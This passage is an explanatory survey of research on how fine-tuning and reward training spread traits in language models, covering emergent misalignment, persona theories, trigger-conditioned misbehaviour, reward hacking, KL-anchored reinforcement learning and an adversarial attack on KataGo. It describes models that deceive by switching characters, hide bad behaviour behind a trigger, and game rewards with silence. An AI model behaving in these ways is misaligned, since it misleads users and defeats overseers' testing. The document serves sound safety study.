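A more serious possibility is that the model has goals of its own and only acts the part of the assistant. People who hold this view often picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, wearing a friendly mask. In an unfamiliar situation, the model might stop acting as the assistant and pursue its own goals. At the other extreme is the view that the model is like an operating system, which runs the assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own.

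Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate view, in which later training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, so studying the characters' honesty would not reveal the problem.

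The main reason Anthropic's researchers give for expecting the characters to account for most goal-directed behaviour is an inductive bias. A base model can already produce many kinds of people pursuing many kinds of goals. Training should adapt this ability more easily than it builds a new one, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But training can also build an ability from nothing, since networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without any human games. The researchers are unsure whether the theory will hold as developers expand later training.

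In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, a task the model usually prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The base model gave each side about 50%.

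Nothing would lead a pure text predictor to favour either side of a coin, so later training must change more than the assistant's own lines. The result does not show what else it changes. The model might have preferences of its own, the assistant's traits might carry over into everything the model writes, or the model might have learned to produce stories that turn out as the assistant would like. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format. It continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a base model would, which counts against a hidden agent with constant goals.

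### Can the theory be wrong?

Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make almost any odd behaviour compatible with the theory. Human-like behaviour fits it directly, and defenders can attribute anything else to the model portraying a person badly. To make that second explanation testable, researchers would need to measure the model's abilities separately and show that the failures occur where those abilities run out, which is not the case in the arithmetic example.

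The successes raise a similar problem. Most people who write insecure code are careless, and very few are malicious. If fine-tuning on insecure code had produced a clumsy but friendly assistant, the theory could have explained that too. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible assistants, 989 are careful, 10 are careless and 1 is malicious. If careless and malicious programmers are both twice as likely as careful ones to write each example, then after ten examples the weights are

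$$989 : 10{,}240 : 1{,}024$$

and the malicious character has a probability of about 8%. If a malicious programmer is three times as likely instead, the last number becomes 59,049 and the probability about 84%. In both cases the theory predicts a rise from 0.1%, so it would be wrong if malicious answers did not become more common at all. But it cannot say whether the rise will be modest or overwhelming until someone measures the ratios.

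In principle, researchers could use a base model to estimate how often the writers of a given kind of answer show other traits, publish a prediction, and then fine-tune the model to test it. Repeated failures would count against the theory, and so would an assistant with a stable goal that no character in its training text would have. *The persona selection model* lists open questions, including what exactly a persona is and which kinds of learning the theory rules out. Until these are answered, the theory is more useful for suggesting which way behaviour will shift than for ruling out a dangerous surprise.

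## How far a trait learned in fine-tuning spreads

The persona selection model doesn't predict how far a trait will spread after fine-tuning, and in 2026 several teams looked for ways to predict this. Some measured how often a trait taught in one subject appears in other subjects, and others how often a trait taught under one set of instructions appears under different ones.

### One line for several models

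Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to be either unsafe or sycophantic. For the unsafe trait, the training data was dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a new skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. For sycophancy, it was answers that agreed with whatever the user believed about law or medicine.

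The researchers varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings to produce models that showed the trait anywhere from rarely to almost always. Another language model then judged how often each model showed the trait, both in the subject it was trained on and in others, such as cooking or home repairs.

The two rates were linearly related on a probit scale, as Miller and colleagues had found for classifier accuracy before and after a shift. For each pair of subjects, a single line fitted all five models, including Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. $R^2$ was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main comparison.

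Because a line can fit existing data well and still predict poorly, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, $R^2$ was negative, meaning the line did worse than always guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. A developer could use such predictions to see that a trait will probably appear in half of all answers on another subject, but not to show that unsafe answers will stay below 1%.

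### What the slope means for a developer

The slope measures how quickly the trait grows elsewhere as it grows in the training subject. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice 2.3% of the time on both medicine and home repairs, and a developer fine-tunes it on bad medical advice. The table shows what would happen to its advice on home repairs with two different slopes:

| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe repair advice, slope 0.63 | Unsafe repair advice, slope 0.37 |
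|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 23% | 10% |
| 97.7% | 70% | 30% |

The starting rate is invented, but the slopes come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who got 0.63 for this pair of subjects when they trained only the first three layers of each network and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

Most of the usual settings hardly changed the slope. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, and low-rank training restricts their changes to a simple form. In the largest model, neither changed the slope by more than 0.13, though either might be expected to keep a trait from spreading. When these methods or shorter training reduce the spread, it is mostly because the model has learned less of the trait. That is fine if the trait was an accident, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a model to give convincing bad medical advice, perhaps to test students, and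 stay sensible about everything else.

Training only late layers comes closer to what that developer needs. It gave a lower slope than training early layers for all ten pairs of subjects with unsafe advice. A lower slope does not guarantee less spread, because the lines can also differ in height, so the researchers compared runs that had learned the trait about equally well. As in the table, the slope made little difference until a model had learned the trait well. In 63% of the 1,450 comparisons, the late-layer model gave unsafe advice on the other subject less often, and the median difference was 2 percentage points. Where both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training subject, the late-layer model had the lower rate in 94% of comparisons, by a median of 28 points.

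The method did not limit the spread of sycophancy, which transferred almost fully to other subjects whichever layers were trained. A possible drawback is that it also limits the spread of useful skills. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, late-layer training again gave lower slopes, meaning that this skill transferred less well.

Nobody knows why depth matters. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the network's activity worked best in the middle layers, and the slopes it produced showed no steady trend with depth. Both results count against the obvious guess that the late layers have less access to whatever represents the trait.

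### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, are more optimistic about ordinary training settings. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and saved copies of each model during training. Among the models that became broadly misaligned, the difference from a model trained on secure code became statistically significant only after the model had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task. Stopping training at that point would avoid most of the harm and lose little of the coding ability.

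With bad medical advice, however, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. This agrees with the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained on advice rather than code. Insecure code may be less related to the test questions, so its effect on the answers takes longer to appear. The method could also account for some of the delay, since a significance test can miss a small early rise in misalignment.

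### Goblins under one persona

Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. What the model learns can also appear without that prompt, even when developers expect it not to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, as the model had started to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors.

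Most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

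Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the creatures became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The absolute increase without the prompt was much smaller. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which the model's own answers become fine-tuning data for later training. A search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the data, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to limit mentions of the creatures.

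### Distance from the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a habit taught under one prompt can appear under others because the model's default persona, the one it shows without special instructions, influences every other persona it adopts. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the part that all the personas share, and the trait spreads. The change stays mostly within the trained persona when that persona is far from the default.

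In an initial test, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests by default, with no system prompt. When they then added a prompt telling it to refuse such requests, the model still accepted 26.2% of them. Before training, it had accepted none.

For the main experiment they took four traits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They taught each trait under 15 different system prompts to two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The narrowness of a trait is how much more often it appears under its training prompt than under the others:

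$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

Here $B(s)$ is the rate of the trait under prompt $s$, $s_{\text{tr}}$ is the training prompt, and $S$ is the set of other prompts. If goblins appear in 60% of answers under the training prompt and 10% under the others, the narrowness is 50 percentage points.

Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues located each prompt's persona by averaging the network's internal activity over 10,000 web texts placed after the prompt, and measuring how far the direction of this average was from the one for the default prompt. The correlation between this distance and narrowness, averaged over the four traits, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance would therefore account for about half the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second. They say that distance ranks training prompts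 by how well they keep a trait from spreading, but does not estimate how far a particular trait will spread.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so they also moved a persona and watched what followed. They trained Qwen3-4B, under a "playful mentor" prompt, to give the answers it would have given by default to ordinary web text. Then they taught it the traits under the same prompt:

| | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
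|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful mentor, unchanged | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Moved towards the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Control: an unrelated persona moved | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The last three columns give narrowness in percentage points. As predicted, moving the persona made reward hacking spread completely and sycophancy spread much further. But the goblins still appeared mostly under their own prompt, even with almost no distance left. Sycophancy also became less narrow in the control, so the extra training alone probably explains part of its drop in narrowness.

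The better evidence comes from holding the default persona still. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for any change in the model's answers under the default prompt $s_\emptyset$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

where $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training and $x$ is a user's message. They taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, goblins appeared in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With it, the figures were 61.0% and 4.5%. The penalty applied to only one prompt, but the goblins nearly disappeared from many others, including a noir detective and an amnesiac. This is hard to explain unless those personas share something with the default.

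The same penalty also mostly confined emergent misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on risky financial advice, always after a system message containing the same arbitrary session number. Without the penalty, its answers to general questions were misaligned 57.1% of the time when the number was present and 48.8% when it was absent. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. A developer could use this method to protect ordinary users from behaviour meant for one setting, but someone else could use it to hide bad behaviour behind a trigger, where tests without the trigger would rarely find it.

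One of these results looks at odds with OpenAI's experience. The "playful mentor" prompt is the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins taught under it in the experiment hardly spread. OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but the recycled training data is a likely cause too. If answers that mention goblins enter later fine-tuning without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns them as part of its default persona. When Zhao and colleagues tried something similar, teaching goblins first under the default prompt and then under another, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

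### Signs that exist before fine-tuning

The same model gives far more misaligned answers to some test questions than to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why, mostly using Qwen models with 32 billion parameters.

Training loss was the simplest predictor of the overall level of misalignment. The better a model fitted the harmful examples, the more misaligned it usually became elsewhere. The researchers then tried several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find one that fitted the examples equally well but caused less misalignment elsewhere. Some schedules seemed up to 17 points better on a 100-point scale when tested with only 24 questions, but the largest advantage was about 4 points with 200 or more. The settings again appear to control how much a model learns but to have little effect on how far what it learns spreads.

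Zhang and colleagues recorded the network's activity on each question before fine-tuning and used it to predict how harmful the answers would be afterwards. A simple statistical model based on this activity explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness. How a model represents an unfamiliar question before fine-tuning therefore partly determines what it will do on that question afterwards. The rest depends on the fine-tuning data and on chance.

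The misaligned character may also exist in the model before fine-tuning, as the persona selection model predicts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by finding a small set of directions in a model's activity that were common to harmful training in four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

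The same experiments showed that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made broad misalignment worse, even though each subject then had fewer bad examples. A model trained on bad advice about cars, medicine and money is less likely to learn a rule about any one of them, because a generally harmful character explains all the examples.

### A cure that depended on answer length

All these results depend on measuring misalignment reliably. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, as expected. In the second, 40 safe examples were enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the third.

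When the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, most of the model's rapid recovery from misalignment disappeared, and a new round of risky advice could misalign it again. Before that, the safe answers had been much longer than the risky ones, and misalignment had seemed easy to cure, with lasting protection.

This casts doubt on earlier reports of quick recovery, including OpenAI's finding that a short round of training on good examples reversed the effect of insecure code. Rao and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so that finding may still hold. They also conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment in general is weaker than claimed, which goes further than their results. Their own model did become misaligned, and only the recovery depended on length. Their evidence is also thin, since it comes from one model and eight test questions.

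Small sets of test questions are a common problem. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the team that discovered emergent misalignment picked its eight best-known questions after seeing the answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those eight, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The judge matters even more, because nearly all these studies use a language model to score the answers, and changing its instructions can change the result several times over. Mukherjee and colleagues had one judge score about 547,000 answers twice. It classified 25.4% of them as unsafe under their own instructions, which count any advice that could plausibly lead to harm, and 4.3% under those from the original work on emergent misalignment. Under both sets of instructions, the rates in the two subjects still followed a line, and late-layer training still gave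 the lower slope. Comparisons between models scored in the same way are therefore much more trustworthy than any single rate.

### Which models are susceptible

Larger models may be more at risk of misalignment, but the evidence conflicts. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code caused misalignment in both training runs for only 2 of the 12 open models, and these were the only two finished assistants with more than 200 billion parameters. Model size had a correlation of 0.67 with the severity of misalignment. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice affected all 12 models.

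Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between a model's size and how much it changed. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible), a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 0.565, a Llama model five times its size scored 0.306, and the recent Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. None of the eight had more than 70 billion parameters, so a risk that begins around 200 billion would not have shown up.

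Qwen3.8-27B's score may reflect its design more than its character. The fine-tuning method could adjust attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the others use a different mechanism. If the design explains the score, that is another sign that how far a trait spreads depends on which parts of a network training can change. Ministral's high score is also doubtful, because fine-tuning made that model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its bad answers may simply be mistakes.

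Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of bad behaviour. So a line that accurately predicts the overall rate of unsafe answers could still miss a large rise in deception.

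The evidence for the probit line for traits comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the evidence for the persona hierarchy model comes from two models with at most 8 billion. The goblins are the only case here from a widely used product. They fit the general idea that a trait can appear outside the prompt it was trained with. But OpenAI found the cause by searching its rewards and data after users had complained, and it could not have known from either rule to look for goblins in advance.

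## Reinforcement learning on top of human imitation

The word "goblin" spread in OpenAI's model because a reward favoured it and the model already used it now and then. Reinforcement learning often works this way on a model that has learned to imitate people, making its existing behaviours more common when they score well. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which preserves much of its human-like behaviour. How the trained model handles unfamiliar inputs depends on both the reward and what the original model does with those inputs.

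### How a reward changes the odds

Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy and $r(x)$ the reward for an action or a whole answer $x$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of departure from the original policy costs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible policy, which in this notation is

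$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective shows why:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose people take a certain action 1% of the time, and it earns 1 more point than any alternative. With $\beta = 0.2$, the reward multiplies the odds of the action by $e^5$, or about 148. The odds go from 1 to 99 to about 148 to 99, so the probability rises to 60%. The table shows the effect of other penalties, and what happens to an action that people take once in a million times:

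| $\beta$ | Action people take 1% of the time | Action people take once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

This is Bayes' rule with the original policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A large enough reward can make any action common unless the original policy gave it a probability of exactly zero, in which case it stays at zero. The original policy's smallest probabilities can therefore determine what it does after training, even though they hardly matter when it only imitates.

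Reinforcement learning also trains the policy on situations that its own actions produce, including those that follow its mistakes. Cloning from human demonstrations leaves out the situations that follow the policy's mistakes, and these cause its errors to compound.

### Partners who follow human conventions

A program can also learn without human data by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, ideal self-play arrives at a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. Self-play has no such guarantee in cooperative games, because many conventions work equally well and people use only a few of them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that agents that invented their own way to communicate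 would almost certainly not arrive at English.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They reveal their moves simultaneously, and a player can hardly win without help from others. In the no-press version, players can't send messages, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, learned by self-play alone. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

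Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play with a KL penalty towards a policy cloned from human games. They varied the strength of the penalty at random, so the simulated players ranged from close imitators of people to ones that mostly pursued reward. Diplodocus then chose its own moves with a weak penalty. It could therefore plan for human-like behaviour from others without copying human mistakes.

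They tested two versions in a tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100%, so the average is about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score over 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human anchor | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human anchor | 26% |
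| BRBot | Learned to beat imitations of people | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% |

DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games, while Diplodocus-High ranked first. The standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is convincing. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

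Another agent, DNVI, started from human imitation and then trained by self-play with no penalty. Despite that start, its moves became less human-like as training went on. It scored 15% against a mixed group of agents, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

Driving raises a similar problem, since a car must fit in with the habits of other road users. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) applied a human anchor to simulated cars, but a slow simulator limited training to 140 million steps of self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, and asked how much human data the anchor needs. Their reward was 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the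 road, with no specific penalty for driving in reverse or on the wrong side.

They cloned anchors from different amounts of human driving, trained a policy with each, and put the resulting cars among recordings of human traffic:

| Human driving data | Collisions the car caused | Left the road | Reached the destination with no collision or departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
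| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, the car caused two thirds fewer collisions. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving caused more, at 1.6%. In one example, the policy without an anchor squeezed through narrow gaps, while the anchored one waited for others to pass. But the anchored cars left the road more often, so the share of fully successful trips hardly changed with 30 minutes of data and fell with ten minutes. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the car. A real driver might have braked for the aggressive car or been confused by the cautious one, so these figures do not show how the cars would perform among live drivers.

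The exponential formula does not apply exactly here, because Cornelisse and colleagues measured the KL divergence in the other direction, from the anchor to the policy. Their penalty mainly discourages the policy from giving up actions that the anchor favours. It still allows actions to which the anchor gives zero probability.

### Go programs and rings of stones

Self-play can leave a program with weaknesses even in Go, where it should do well without a human anchor because the two players have opposed interests. KataGo, a program trained by self-play, is far stronger than human champions, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent, trained specifically to defeat KataGo, that wins with a strange strategy. The opponent steers the game towards a cyclic group, a chain of stones that closes into a ring, which KataGo fails to protect from capture.

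The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo used up to 10 million steps of search per move, so more computation during the game did not remove the weakness. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The guarantee for two-player games applies to an exact solution, and KataGo only approximates one. It trains on positions from its own games, where large rings are apparently rare. A cloned policy has a similar problem in states that people never visited, but KataGo's training data is limited by its own play. Large rings are also rare in human games, so a penalty for departing from human play would probably not have helped much.

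KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions by training the attacker further. A new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps per move.

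Those win rates were lower than the original attack's win rate against the unrepaired program, so the extra training helped. KataGo had apparently learned to defend the kinds of ring in its training data without learning a rule that covers every ring.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

If the penalty were for departing from what real people do, the formula would keep the probability of anything people never do at zero. But developers have only a model of people, which may give a small probability to things no person would do. In the earlier example, the reward would still raise the action's probability from 1% to 60% even if people never take that action and the 1% reflects only the model's uncertainty.

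Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the danger is greatest in new situations. They analyse an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which mixes all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. For every program that describes a person's behaviour, there is another that behaves identically until some new event and then pursues the reward as well as it can. If the second program needs $\Delta$ extra bits, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. No amount of human data from before the event changes this ratio, because both programs predict that data equally well.

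A policy that switches at the event therefore departs from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it continues afterwards. $\Delta$ counts the extra bits needed to describe the reward, the event and a target level of reward, plus a fixed amount of code for planning, so it is smaller when the event is simpler.

The agent incurs the penalty for switching only once, but it can keep collecting the reward. Suppose the addition takes 1,000 bits, which is 693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With $\beta = 0.2$ the penalty is about 139 points, so switching is worthwhile if it earns more than 139 extra points over the agent's lifetime.

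More human data helps only because an event can no longer serve as the trigger once it has happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extraordinarily slowly as data accumulate. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

To conclude from the theorem that pursuing the reward is harmful, we must also assume that the reward differs from what people want and that the agent is capable enough to exploit the difference. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao and others, who trained models on an imperfect copy of a reward. As a model moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell.

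One experiment tested part of the theory by training agents to write a teacher's lines in a chat. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the anchor. The reward was higher when a second model judged the student's reply to be more positive. Each agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the anchor for the whole chat, instead of a penalty.

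The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget for divergence from Mixtral. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so each further one used almost none. In longer chats with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent. A limit on the average divergence per token would therefore give a false sense of safety.

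A budget of 10 nats roughly lets the agent switch to a behaviour that the anchor, a model of people, shows in one of every $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) chats. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model of people but moved further than that from people themselves. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' in about 85% of comparisons, and above the 20-nat agents' in about 89%.

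The experiment supports the claim that reward can amplify simple behaviour that people rarely show. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The theorem relies on reward-seeking itself having a short description. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

One proposal is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps all the reasonably likely hypotheses about how a person would act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives braking 90% and swerving 10%, and another gives braking 70% and swerving 30%. The imitator then brakes with probability 70%, swerves with probability 10%, and asks a person for help with the remaining 20%. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action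 a higher probability than the person would. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person.

Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator for a large model. The imitator would also sometimes stop and wait for help, and it might block useful actions that no person would think of.

### Demonstrations or rewards

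Developers can also teach a new task through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on GeneralPoints, a card game that uses arithmetic to reach a target number, and V-IRL, a navigation task set in real street scenes. Suppose a model learns such a card game with kings worth 13 and must then play with kings worth 10. A model that has memorized solutions will fail, while one that has learned to work towards the target number may adapt.

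After reinforcement learning, models performed better when either the rules or the visual inputs changed, whereas models fine-tuned on demonstrations tended to memorize the training rules. On the card game, rewarding only the final outcome also improved the models' ability to recognize what was in the image. But the models first needed some fine-tuning on demonstrations to give answers in a stable format, without which reinforcement learning was ineffective.

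One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the original model less. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that models forget less of their earlier abilities when they learn from their own attempts, because this favours solutions close to the original policy. An example shows how the two methods can differ. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A 20% of the time, B 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. A reward that treats A and B equally leaves their ratio unchanged in the formula, so a model that has become fully accurate gives A about 95% of the time. Its divergence from the original is

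$$-\ln(0.20 + 0.01) \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

which is the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If every demonstration gives B, the fully trained model always answers B, and the divergence is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6 nats. Both models are perfect on this question, but the second had to change much more, and the change may carry over to unrelated questions.

The example also shows that fine-tuning's disadvantage comes partly from the choice of demonstrations. If the demonstrations had given A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, fine-tuning would have produced almost the same model as training on the reward. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes the same argument about vision-language models and proposes closing the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning already filters its data to some extent, because a question that the model always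 or never gets right doesn't help determine which attempts to favour. The paper also cites evidence that small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

Rewards therefore have an advantage over ordinary demonstrations, but not necessarily over well-chosen ones. The usefulness of good generalization also depends on what the agent learned from the reward. For example, the CoinRun agent could still move skillfully through new levels, but it ran past the coin.

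### Results that people had not found

A reward can also make a model better than the people it imitates, if good answers can be identified without relying on human opinion. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT that disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The task in 3-SAT is to find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which is met if at least one of three requirements holds. With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ possible combinations. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time must grow at least as fast as some fixed number above 1 raised to the power $n$. The new algorithms need only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent shrinks toward zero as a fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows.

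Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, both companies published their proofs in ordinary language and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that the algorithms don't settle whether P equals NP, the larger question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

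A model that only copied the experts would probably not have looked for such an algorithm for long, because hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an interview with three leading researchers in the field. But one of them, Ryan Williams, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, so the human record did not rule the idea out. A reward can help most in cases like this, where an idea is unpopular but not unthinkable and a computer can check whether it works.

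Training on human text can also make a model doubt its own results. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased Claude model worked on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. The model improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that obey the hypothesis, but at first it doubted the finding and needed encouragement to continue. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited.

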